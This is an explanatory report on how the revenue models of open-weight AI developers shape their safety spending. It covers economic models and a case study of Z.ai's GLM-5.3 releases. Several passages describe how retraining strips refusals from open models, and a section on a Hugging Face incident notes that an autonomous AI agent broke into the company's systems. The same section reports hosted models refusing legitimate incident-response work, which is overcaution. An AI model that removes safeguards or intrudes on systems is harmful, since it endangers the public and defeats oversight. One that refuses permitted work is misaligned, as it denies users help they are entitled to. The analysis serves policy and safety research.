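# How revenue models of open-weight AI developers shape their safety investment

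## What open-weight developers release and how they are paid

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Developers of these models include Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, non-profit institutes and public research consortia. They give away what cost them most to make, so they can't rely on selling exclusive access to it. Their money has to come from customers who want a service around the model, another line of business, a government or a donor. This source of money, the developer's funding model, may affect its safety investment, which is the money, staff time and computing power it spends, and the release delays it accepts, to reduce harm from a model.

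### What the weights are

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The finished weights determine how the model responds to any input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, or train it further on new data (known as fine-tuning), without paying that cost.

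Most of these models are not fully open source, although press coverage often describes them as "open source". A fully open-source release includes the training code and enough information about the data for someone else to study and rebuild the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight, and a smaller group as fully open source. The smaller group includes OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The browser maker Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe that the formal definition requires. Commercial developers have a reason to withhold the recipe, since it is one of the few things a rival cannot copy from the download.

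### Why release is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. Its view is somewhat credible because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the document, is a large open-weight developer. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find one.

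The developer also cannot monitor copies of the model that others run. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, spot patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can add service guardrails, the filters and monitoring on a host's servers, and tighten them when a new danger appears. The released weights include none of these protections. If the developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the correction only works where downstream users choose to adopt it.

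Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does come with the released weights, but users can remove it. OpenAI's own researchers tried this while the company was preparing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. A later test of 21 popular open-weight models found the same weakness in every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

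This concern has limits, because the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Outside researchers can also examine an open model in ways that would require a closed developer's permission, and they do some of this work at no cost to the developer. But they do it after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model. A closed developer can spread its safety spending over the life of a product, whereas an open-weight developer has to spend nearly all of the money before the first download, when the model hasn't earned anything.

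### Usage without matching income

Anyone may host an open-weight model and sell access to it, subject to its licence. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in 2025 sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, a closed one. Hosts of the same model compete on price and speed, and since most of them did not pay to train it, the price falls towards the cost of computing. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives the resulting average prices per million tokens (units of text about the size of a word) as 23 cents for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. A developer that hosts its own open model also has to sell near the lower price, but it still has to recover the cost of training.

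Open models are usually said to account for about 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) attributes both figures to Mozilla's report, but Mozilla's July 2026 announcement of the report gives 4% of revenue and roughly a third of usage. The 20% figure matches an earlier measurement by Nagle and Yue, who found that open models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue between May and September 2025. Mozilla's 4% probably comes from the same data. If so, the announcement compares a later usage share with an earlier revenue share, which makes the gap look wider than it was in either period.

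Nagle and Yue's data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to competing hosts and carries just under 1% of the market for running language models. They estimated revenue by multiplying the tokens each model processed by the lowest price on offer. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that organisations run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built for switching between models, so they may favour open models more than other buyers do. In these data, open models earned about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, calculated by dividing each group's share of revenue by its share of tokens.

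The usage figure is now out of date. Mozilla found that by August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. In the same month, DeepSeek raised its list price for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla records as the first such increase for an open model. The revenue share may therefore have risen since 2025, but it is unclear by how much.

A more important gap for a developer's budget is that these numbers count all revenue from open models, whoever collects it. A developer's capture share is the fraction of all revenue from running its model that goes to the developer rather than to other hosts. In one week of September 2025, DeepSeek's models brought in about $76,000 on OpenRouter, compared with $2.7 million for those of the US company Anthropic. If DeepSeek had been one of sixteen hosts splitting the $76,000 equally, it would have received less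 than $5,000. The actual split is unknown because Nagle and Yue had no data on which host served which request.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, built an economic model of why companies open their AI models and fitted it to data from Hugging Face. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They explain the gap by long-run gains: outsiders adapt the model, the developer learns from their work, and its next model improves and attracts more users. But the method assumes that developers choose rationally and infers the long-run value that would justify their choices, so it cannot show whether developers are right to expect those gains. The immediate shortfall is easier to accept, and it means that developers need other funding in the meantime.

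### Six funding models

The table sets out where that money comes from, with examples of developers that draw on each source.

| Funding model | Example developers | Main payer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | DeepSeek, Z.ai | People and companies that use the model on the developer's own servers, usually for a fee per token |
| Licence fees and cloud revenue sharing | Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Other companies that host the model or build large products on it |
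| Enterprise contracts | Mistral AI | Companies and public bodies that want private installation, adaptation or support |
| Subsidy from another business | Meta, Alibaba | Customers of the other business, such as advertisers or cloud users |
| Crypto tokens | Templar | Buyers of a digital token linked to the project |
| Government or charitable money | The Swiss public consortium behind Apertus, Ai2 | Taxpayers and donors |

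Few developers fit in a single row of the table. Moonshot AI sells hosted access to its Kimi models, and the Kimi K3 licence also requires hosting businesses above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement. Alibaba gives Qwen away on permissive terms, sells access to it through its own cloud, and can cover losses on both with money from its other businesses. The table lists each developer under a prominent source of money, but a developer's mix of sources can change within a year.

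The table omits investors' capital because it is not revenue. A start-up can pay for several generations of models with venture funding while its customers contribute very little, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) mentions valuations of several billion dollars among open-model companies. Investors at those valuations are betting that one of the six revenue sources in the table will pay off later. A developer with plenty of capital and few sales can afford careful safety testing today, but it answers to shareholders who expect growth, and its staff know when the money will run out.

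### Safety practices and what they cost

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so any comparison has to rely on their visible safety practices, which are imperfect signs of that spending. The cost of these practices varies widely.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used biology tests on tasks such as finding errors in laboratory protocols and planning attacks, and cybersecurity tests that required the model to solve hacking puzzles or work its way through a simulated network. Running a public test takes some computing and staff time. Writing new questions with specialists and paying experts to take the same test for comparison costs far more.

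The ordinary version of the test can mislead, though, when a model is open-weight. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained it, it scored above human experts. A *worst-case fine-tuning evaluation* tests how dangerous a model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals, then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of the biology tests, and only marginally better overall than existing open-weight models. Those results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison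 understates what those models could do.

This is probably the most expensive practice of the six. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. What OpenAI itself spent is not public, but a developer needs similar kinds of resources to imitate such an attacker faithfully. It also needs engineers who would otherwise be improving the product.

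In an *outside evaluation*, an organisation that the developer does not control does some of the testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests of gpt-oss. The developer may have to pay fees, and it has to share an unreleased model and wait for the results. Two competing models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while gpt-oss was in preparation, too late for SecureBio to include them in its analysis.

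The investor Tunguz describes leadership among open models on OpenRouter passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then to others within months, with usage surging after each launch. A developer that holds a model back for six weeks of testing may lose a good part of its time near the top. *Staged release* deliberately accepts some of that delay. The developer opens access in steps, for example hosted access first and weights later, so that it can find problems while it can still act on them. The effect of the delay depends on the funding model, since a developer that sells hosted access has no competing hosts during the first stage and may gain from the wait.

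The remaining two practices are documents. A *model card* accompanies a model and states its intended uses, limits and test results. Writing one takes little time once the developer has run the tests. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for which safeguards or release limits it will apply, depending on the dangers it measures in a model. Drafting one is also cheap, and the developer incurs further costs only when a model crosses a threshold and the rules require it to add protection, postpone the launch or keep the weights private.

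### Why practices are only signs of investment

Developers almost never disclose their safety budgets, and even they would struggle to calculate them, because the same engineers and computers are used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions. Outsiders see only the results that a company decides to publish.

Some of those results look more expensive to produce than they were. A model card that reports a few public tests can resemble one that rests on months of expert work. Frameworks are also hard to judge, because outsiders can read a developer's promises but often can't see whether it keeps them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of that year without a public assessment against its own framework, and that outsiders had no way to verify whether any developer's framework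 was in force. Meta has since introduced reports meant to show how it meets its standards, which partly addresses the problem for that company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta and three leading closed developers had weakened earlier commitments.

Spending on safety can also fail to improve it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training material, but Wallace and colleagues later found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biological abilities. The public knows this only because OpenAI reported the result.

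Other work is never published. A developer may withhold test results because they are embarrassing, because nobody has time to write them up, or because the details would help an attacker. OpenAI gave only an outline of its retraining method to avoid helping attackers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its criteria for adequate testing. Such reviews depend on what developers disclose, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing can look the same as one that never tested.

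## Why a source of revenue might change spending on safety

Developers keep their safety budgets private, so the claim that funding affects those budgets has to rest on both observation and an explanation of how money from a particular source would change a developer's decisions. Economists and computer scientists have worked out parts of that explanation, mostly for companies that sell access to closed models, and some of it also applies to developers of open-weight models.

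### Five channels

A source of revenue could affect safety investment through what buyers will pay for, how much of any harm the developer bears, what conditions funders set, how much a delay costs, and how much cash is available.

Buyers pay for safety when an unsafe model would hurt them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay the model's provider for extra safety training. It has no similar reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger plan a biological attack, because it would bear almost none of that harm.

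Some buyers want fewer safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis on its own copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Such refusals prevent some misuse, but here they drove away a customer with a legitimate need.

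Harm caused by a model can hurt its developer through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example is intimate imagery made without consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. Open weights make tracing harder. They often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries, which makes it difficult to establish who is accountable, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A developer's other business probably matters too, because a company with a large established business can lose more in a scandal than a start-up, whose losses are limited to what it owns.

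Funders can attach conditions to their money. A government, charity or investor could require evaluations before paying. Such funding may add less to total safety investment than the amount given. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy for the provider's safety work raises the total only if the companies using the provider's AI have already stopped doing their own safety work. Otherwise, they cut back by as much as the provider adds.

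Delay costs money when rivals are moving quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones. The wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies widely. In the five releases that Commey compares, OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights after 264 days and Moonshot AI published the Kimi K3 weights after eleven, while the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Commey chose these cases to show the range, so they don't establish a trend, and a wait doesn't prove that the developer spent it on testing. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 from the first day, so waiting to publish the weights may not have cost it sales.

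Finally, revenue affects how much a developer can afford to spend on safety. Tsoy finds that competition gives companies a motive to be safer than their rivals but can still reduce safety spending, because it lowers the profits that would pay for the work. But having money doesn't by itself give a developer a reason to spend it on safety rather than on a larger training run.

### An illustration with invented numbers

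These channels can have opposing effects on safety spending, and a small model helps show how they combine. The model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a release would cause expected harm of H0 if the developer spent nothing on safety, and that spending s million dollars reduces the harm to H0·exp(−k·s). Each million then removes the same proportion of whatever harm remains, so early spending does the most good. The developer bears a share b of the harm. Each million spent on safety also raises the total revenue from running the model, across all hosts, by m million, and the developer's capture share is a. It chooses s to make its net cost as small as possible:

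s + b·H0·exp(−k·s) − a·m·s

The first term is the safety spending, the second is the harm that the developer bears, and the third is the extra revenue it collects. The developer should keep spending until the next million costs more than it brings back. If a·m is below 1, that point is

s = (1/k)·ln(b·k·H0 / (1 − a·m))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If a·m were 1 or more, every million would pay for itself in revenue and the formula would not apply.

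The table uses H0 = 100 million dollars and k = 0.1 per million, so the first million removes about 9.5 million dollars of expected harm.

| Share of harm borne (b) | Capture share (a) | Revenue effect (m) | Best spending ($ million) | Expected harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | any | 0 | 11.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | any | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 28.0 |
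| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 23.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 7.3 | 48.3 |

In the first three rows, safety has no effect on revenue. A developer that bears all of the harm spends 23.0 million on safety, and one that bears 30% spends 11.0 million. At 10%, spending falls to zero, because even the first million would save the developer only about 0.95 million.

The next two rows add customers who pay for safety. When the developer captures 20% of hosting revenue, its spending rises only slightly, to 12.7 million. At 90% it spends 23.7 million, more than it would if it bore all of the harm and earned nothing from safety. Revenue can partly replace liability. A developer that bears only 10% of the harm would also spend 12.7 million if it captured 90% of the revenue.

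In the last two rows, customers dislike the safeguards, as Hugging Face's response team did, and each million spent on safety work reduces revenue by half a million. The developer with the high capture share spends less on safety than the one with the low share. A high capture share makes a developer more responsive to its customers, which improves safety only if those customers want a safer model.

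The remaining channels are release delays, funders' conditions and available cash. If each million spent on safety also delays the release enough to lose half a million in sales, the developer in the second row cuts its safety spending from 11.0 to 6.9 million. A funder's condition sets a minimum for that spending. The developer also can't spend more cash than it has, so one with 5 million to spare would spend all of it in every row except the third, where it would spend nothing.

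The assumption that m stays constant is unrealistic, since a customer probably cares more about the first round of testing than the tenth. The share b is also hard to estimate for any real company. Commey uses a counterpart to b, assuming that a laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of harm it takes into account. Commey points out that a company may, as a result, release a model too freely because others will suffer the harm from misuse, or keep it closed to protect subscription income when a release would have helped people defend themselves.

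### Guardrails and released weights

The illustration treats all safety spending as equally useful, which is a serious simplification for an open-weight developer because hosting customers may pay for service guardrails that don't affect downloaded copies. Suppose all of the harm in the example comes from downloaded copies and customers pay extra only for guardrails. A developer that bears 30% of the harm would then spend 11.0 million on making the weights safer, whatever its capture share, and any further spending would go to guardrails. An outsider who saw the total rise could easily conclude, wrongly, that the released model had become safer.

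A low capture share strengthens this preference for guardrails. If the developer trains a safer model, every host can sell it and take part of the extra revenue. Guardrails stay on the developer's servers, so rival hosts can't copy them from the download and the developer keeps the whole gain.

Some developers publish guardrail software alongside their weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but note that anyone running the model can easily switch them off. The tools mainly help companies that already want to run the model responsibly.

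Safeguards inside the weights would protect more people, but Casper and a large group of colleagues judge that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust ones. They do not measure those incentives, but their account of the technology makes the judgment plausible. In independent tests, the best defences against harmful retraining have lasted for only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a model that withstood thousands of steps. A developer that pays for this research therefore has little to advertise. Casper and colleagues checked ten widely downloaded model families and found no reports of this kind of defensive training for any of them.

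Some lasting safeguards are inexpensive. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Results have been mixed, and OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss achieved little. But where filtering works, even a developer that bears only a small share of the harm might find it worth paying for.

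### Economic models of developers and adapters

Most of the formal research is about chains of companies in which one develops a general model and others adapt it for particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) set out the basic version in *Fine-Tuning Games*. The developer and the adapter first agree how to split the revenue, then the developer invests in the model, and then the adapter decides how much to improve it. They found that adapters either contribute work, free-ride by selling the model as it is, or stay out of the market. This version covers the model's performance but not its safety.

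The same three researchers added safety in a later paper. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, assume that revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and that the cost of safety work rises with the square of the effort. Without regulation, the developer supplies safety of

δ·r / (2·c0)

where δ is its share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c0 sets its costs. Doubling the developer's share doubles its safety work. The adapter then adds (1−δ)·r / (2·c1), where c1 sets the adapter's costs.

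In the main numerical example, r, c0 and c1 all equal 1, and the final product has a safety level of 0.5 however the two companies split the revenue. The developer supplies 0.1 of that with a 20% share and 0.45 with a 90% share, and the adapter supplies the rest. The adapter's customers get the same product either way, but people who download the original weights get only the developer's part, so the split matters a great deal for an open-weight model. In this economic model, a developer that gives its weights away and has no share in anyone's revenue would supply no safety. Real developers do supply some, so they must have other motives, such as reputation or their own values.

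Laufer and colleagues used the model mainly to study regulation. A weak minimum standard that applies only to adapters can make the final product less safe, because the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the adapter to meet the standard. Standards for both companies can raise safety and also leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. In Tsoy's model, which adds competition between adapters and uses a different cost curve, a weak standard for adapters does not reduce safety, so it is unclear how often it would in practice.

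In Tsoy's model, a provider sells access to an AI system to several competing companies. Accidents cost those companies money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer system, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the value it creates. The customers would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit. The provider spends more on safety when it has more bargaining power, has more customers, or charges a flat subscription instead of a fee per token.

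Tsoy also finds that when a regulator moves existing liability from customers to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the new cost. An open-weight developer cannot pass that cost on to people who download its model for free, so the same change could affect it quite differently.

Tsoy discusses open weights only briefly, in an appendix. Companies that use an open model do their own safety work, but the total is generally lower than with a paid model because no provider contributes. This result depends largely on the assumption that the open model comes with only a basic level of safety and that its developer adds nothing further. The whole analysis covers everyday failures, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and leaves out the catastrophic risks that make irreversible release most worrying.

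Revenue may also affect which developers publish their weights at all. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) assume that a developer gives up direct revenue as it becomes more open and gains reputation in return. They also assume that documenting an open model and managing its risks costs more as the model gets stronger. In their model, without regulation, developers of stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed because they can earn more by selling access. Data on actual use partly support this. Jamison and Yu estimate that openness attracts more downstream developers to weaker models, but that this benefit shrinks as quality rises and disappears at a score of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model in their data scored 0.575.

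If companies tend to keep a model closed when it could earn a lot, open-weight developers are disproportionately those with less to gain from selling access. A difference in safety practice between open and closed developers could therefore reflect their incomes, the strength of their models or the decision to publish, and it would be hard to separate the three.

Jamison and Yu also compared open-weight developers and found a statistically clear short-run return from openness only for Alibaba's Qwen. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A developer that expects its reward from future models may want to protect its reputation among the people who build on the current one, which could encourage it to spend on safety. Jamison and Yu did not measure safety spending, so their results can't confirm this. None of the other researchers tested their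 models against actual safety budgets either.

### Outside scrutiny as a substitute

Supporters of open models can object that a developer's own spending is the wrong thing to measure, since outsiders do some of the safety work for free. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Jamison and Yu observe that people who build on open models find safety flaws, sometimes more efficiently than the developer's staff.

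Jamison and Yu's data give some indication of how much developers learn from outsiders. Using 62 pairs of successive models, they estimate that an additional hundred downstream developers are associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the next model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they measure quality with a benchmark of intelligence, the estimate does not show that later models are safer.

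Free help from outsiders may also lead the developer to spend less on safety. In the illustration above, a developer that bears 30% of the harm spends 11.0 million. If outsiders contribute work worth 4 million, its best response is to cut spending to 7.0 million, which leaves the total and the expected harm unchanged. The companies in Tsoy's model react to a provider's safety work in the same way.

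The result is better if outside research makes the developer's own work more effective. Suppose published findings raise k from 0.1 to 0.15. The developer would spend slightly less, 10.0 million, but expected harm would fall from 33.3 million to 22.2 million. Lower spending could then accompany a safer model, so comparing budgets would be misleading.

Both effects probably occur. Published research on how models fail can improve a developer's next model, and a small company could never pay for all of it. But it comes too late to change the training data or release date of the model it examines. Open access also lets users retrain models specifically to disable their safeguards, which Casper and colleagues report has happened to thousands of open-weight text models.

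Developers also influence how much free scrutiny they get. Many take part in programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. However, Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who test a model in good faith. Some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of such tests. Offering a safe harbour costs very little compared with the evaluations it could encourage, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain a refusal.

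## Selling access to hosted models

The commercial argument for publishing the weights of a model sold through hosted access is that free weights work as advertising, even though they give every competitor the same product. A permissive licence lets anyone run the model, which puts it into more tools and companies than a sales team could reach. Programmers try it, build software around it and learn its interface. Some of them later need more capacity or reliability than they can provide themselves, and pay the original developer to run the model.

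Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, is a useful test of this argument because it is listed in Hong Kong and publishes its accounts. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Z.ai reported 825.2 million yuan (about $123 million) of revenue from its API and open platform, 86.5% of its total. A year earlier, they brought in 29.1 million yuan, or 15.2%. Revenue from installing models on customers' own machines fell by a fifth over the same period, partly because some of those customers moved to the API.

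TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), an article on a Chinese technology news site, attributes Z.ai's choice of the permissive MIT licence to its API income. Its reasoning is that a company that earns money from its own API can let anyone deploy the weights, because wider deployment eventually brings users back to its platform. The article's revenue figures match the accounts, but the link to the licence is the writer's inference. Z.ai attributes the growth to better models, more users and heavier use per user. It values open release mainly because wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks. Its revenue breakdown does not show how many paying customers first used a downloaded copy, so the licence could have contributed a lot or very little to the growth.

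### When rival hosts undercut the developer

Z.ai's API business kept 24.6% of its revenue after direct costs, mostly for computing. A rival host with the same direct costs could therefore charge almost a quarter less before losing money. Z.ai could not match that price for long because it also has to pay for training. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the same six months, or about 2.6 yuan for every yuan of API revenue.

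Z.ai raised its prices by 10% when it released the weights of GLM-5.1 in April, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). By late August, its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, while usage had grown more than fortyfold.

Several things probably protect Z.ai's hosting business. Its flagship model, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters, so few customers can run it themselves. Computing power is scarce, and Z.ai has a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips on which it says the cost per token has fallen by 80% this year. It released six versions in about eleven months, so rivals that host its models soon have to retune their servers for a new version. Subscriptions to its coding service tie some customers to its own tools.

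Other hosts are more likely to undercut a developer when its model is small, when it releases new versions slowly, or when computing power is plentiful. Familiarity with the interface does little to keep customers, because OpenRouter can send the same request to any host. A programmer who gets used to GLM may end up paying another company for it.

### The licence for the flagship model

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence with one added condition, according to the reading of the licence text in the consultancy noze's *GLM-5.3*. A company that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into their own products or only relay requests to another host are exempt. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

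The condition is only partly convincing as a safety measure. The largest cloud companies reach many users, but they also tend to have security teams and monitoring. The licence lets a small host with neither offer the model without review. The condition covers the companies best placed to undercut Z.ai, so it gives Z.ai some control over its strongest potential competitors, though there is no public evidence that Z.ai wrote it for that reason.

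### A delay that cost little

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early.

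Z.ai's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights probably lost it few sales, as with Moonshot AI's eleven-day wait with Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a review written before the weights were released, already listed prices for Z.ai's API and subscriptions, and no rival could yet host the model. Z.ai's stated reason for the delay may still be true, but because the delay also benefited the company commercially, it is weak evidence that Z.ai would accept a real loss for safety.

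Regulation may also have played a part. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that policy analysts thought Beijing might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous for open release. A developer that expected new rules would have a reason to show restraint however it made its money.

Hosting revenue also gave Z.ai a reason to build the ability that caused the delay. Axios reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai told investors that cybersecurity was the most advanced of the new lines of work it was piloting. Customers pay for a model that can find flaws in their software, and the same skill helps an attacker who downloads the weights.

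### Ox Alpha

While the GLM-5.3 weights were still on hold, Z.ai tested another model under the alias "Ox Alpha". It appeared on OpenRouter and the programming tool OpenCode on 20 August, free for anyone to use. It became the most-used model on OpenRouter on its first day, and Z.ai counted more than 62 trillion tokens over six days. TMTPost, citing the company, reports more than 500,000 users and 13 million sessions. Z.ai then identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights.

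The sequence resembles a staged release, since hosted access came first and Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model. Half a million users would also expose faults that a laboratory might miss. But a staged release reduces risk only if the developer looks for dangers and is willing to act on what it finds. Z.ai told investors that the purpose was "real-world invocation testing", and the results it gave them were about popularity: leaderboard position, a usage record and a 20% increase in traffic across the two platforms. It did not describe any safety problem found in the test or any change made in response.

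Z.ai had done this before. In February it offered a model anonymously under the name Pony Alpha, and five days later it identified the model as GLM-5. TMTPost records that the company's share price rose by more than 38% that day. Other developers have also tested models anonymously, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) lists earlier examples from OpenAI and the maker of Grok. TMTPost points out that anonymity lets people judge a model without prejudice about its origin, and lets the developer quietly withdraw it if it does badly. Ox Alpha was therefore mainly marketing and product testing. It may also have improved safety, but Z.ai has published no evidence that it did.

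The two August releases also differed in a way that risk alone does not easily explain. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted partners first, but opened Flash to everyone from the start and published its weights six days later. The two models score similarly on a general index of ability, with 60 points for GLM-5.3 and 57 for Flash. The index does not measure hacking, so Flash may be much less dangerous than GLM-5.3. But by 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the larger model.

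For those six days, users also had little idea who was accountable. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), stated that OpenRouter was not the model's developer, owner or provider, and that the anonymous provider kept users' prompts but did not train on them. OpenCode promised that nothing would be retained. TMTPost found that OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models allow training on user content, and could not reconcile the three statements. Users could not check how long their data would be kept or which country's law applied. It was also unclear whether the provider or the marketplace had to meet the EU transparency duties that had taken effect that month.

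Anonymity also weakens the effect of reputation on safety. A researcher who found a serious flaw in Ox Alpha could report it to the marketplace but not directly to the company able to fix it. If the model had caused harm, Z.ai could have withdrawn it before the public knew whose it was. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that outsiders had already guessed the maker from technical clues, so anonymity gave Z.ai imperfect protection. Z.ai also became answerable for what had happened during the test once it claimed the model.

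### The framework written with Concordia AI

Later in 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts an existing framework for advanced AI to open-weight models, and it has six stages:

1. *Risk identification* looks at how publishing the weights changes the risks of misuse and accidents. It leaves out loss of control over AI systems, because the authors found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.
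2. *Risk thresholds* define which dangers are unacceptable and which early signs call for stronger precautions.
3. *Risk analysis* tests the model before and after release, including versions that someone has retrained for harm.
4. *Risk evaluation* places the model in one of three zones. Green allows full release, yellow calls for restricted or staged release, and red suspends release.
5. *Risk mitigation* concentrates on measures that take effect before release or that survive it, such as filtering the training data.
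6. *Risk governance* assigns responsibility within the developer and among the companies that adapt or host the model.

Four dimensions determine where a threshold should lie. *Deployment environment* covers where people use the model and under what controls. *Threat source* covers who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to the developer's. *Enabling capability* is what the model makes possible, which for open weights includes whatever a skilled team could get the model to do by retraining it. *Societal resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

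Tse and colleagues want evaluations of open-weight models to begin at a lower level of capability than evaluations of closed ones. Two models with the same test score can pose quite different risks. If an open and a closed model are equally good at finding software flaws, service guardrails contain some of the danger from the closed model but do not cover downloaded copies of the open one. A professional team can also strip out the open model's safeguards and repost it, after which people with no technical skill can use it.

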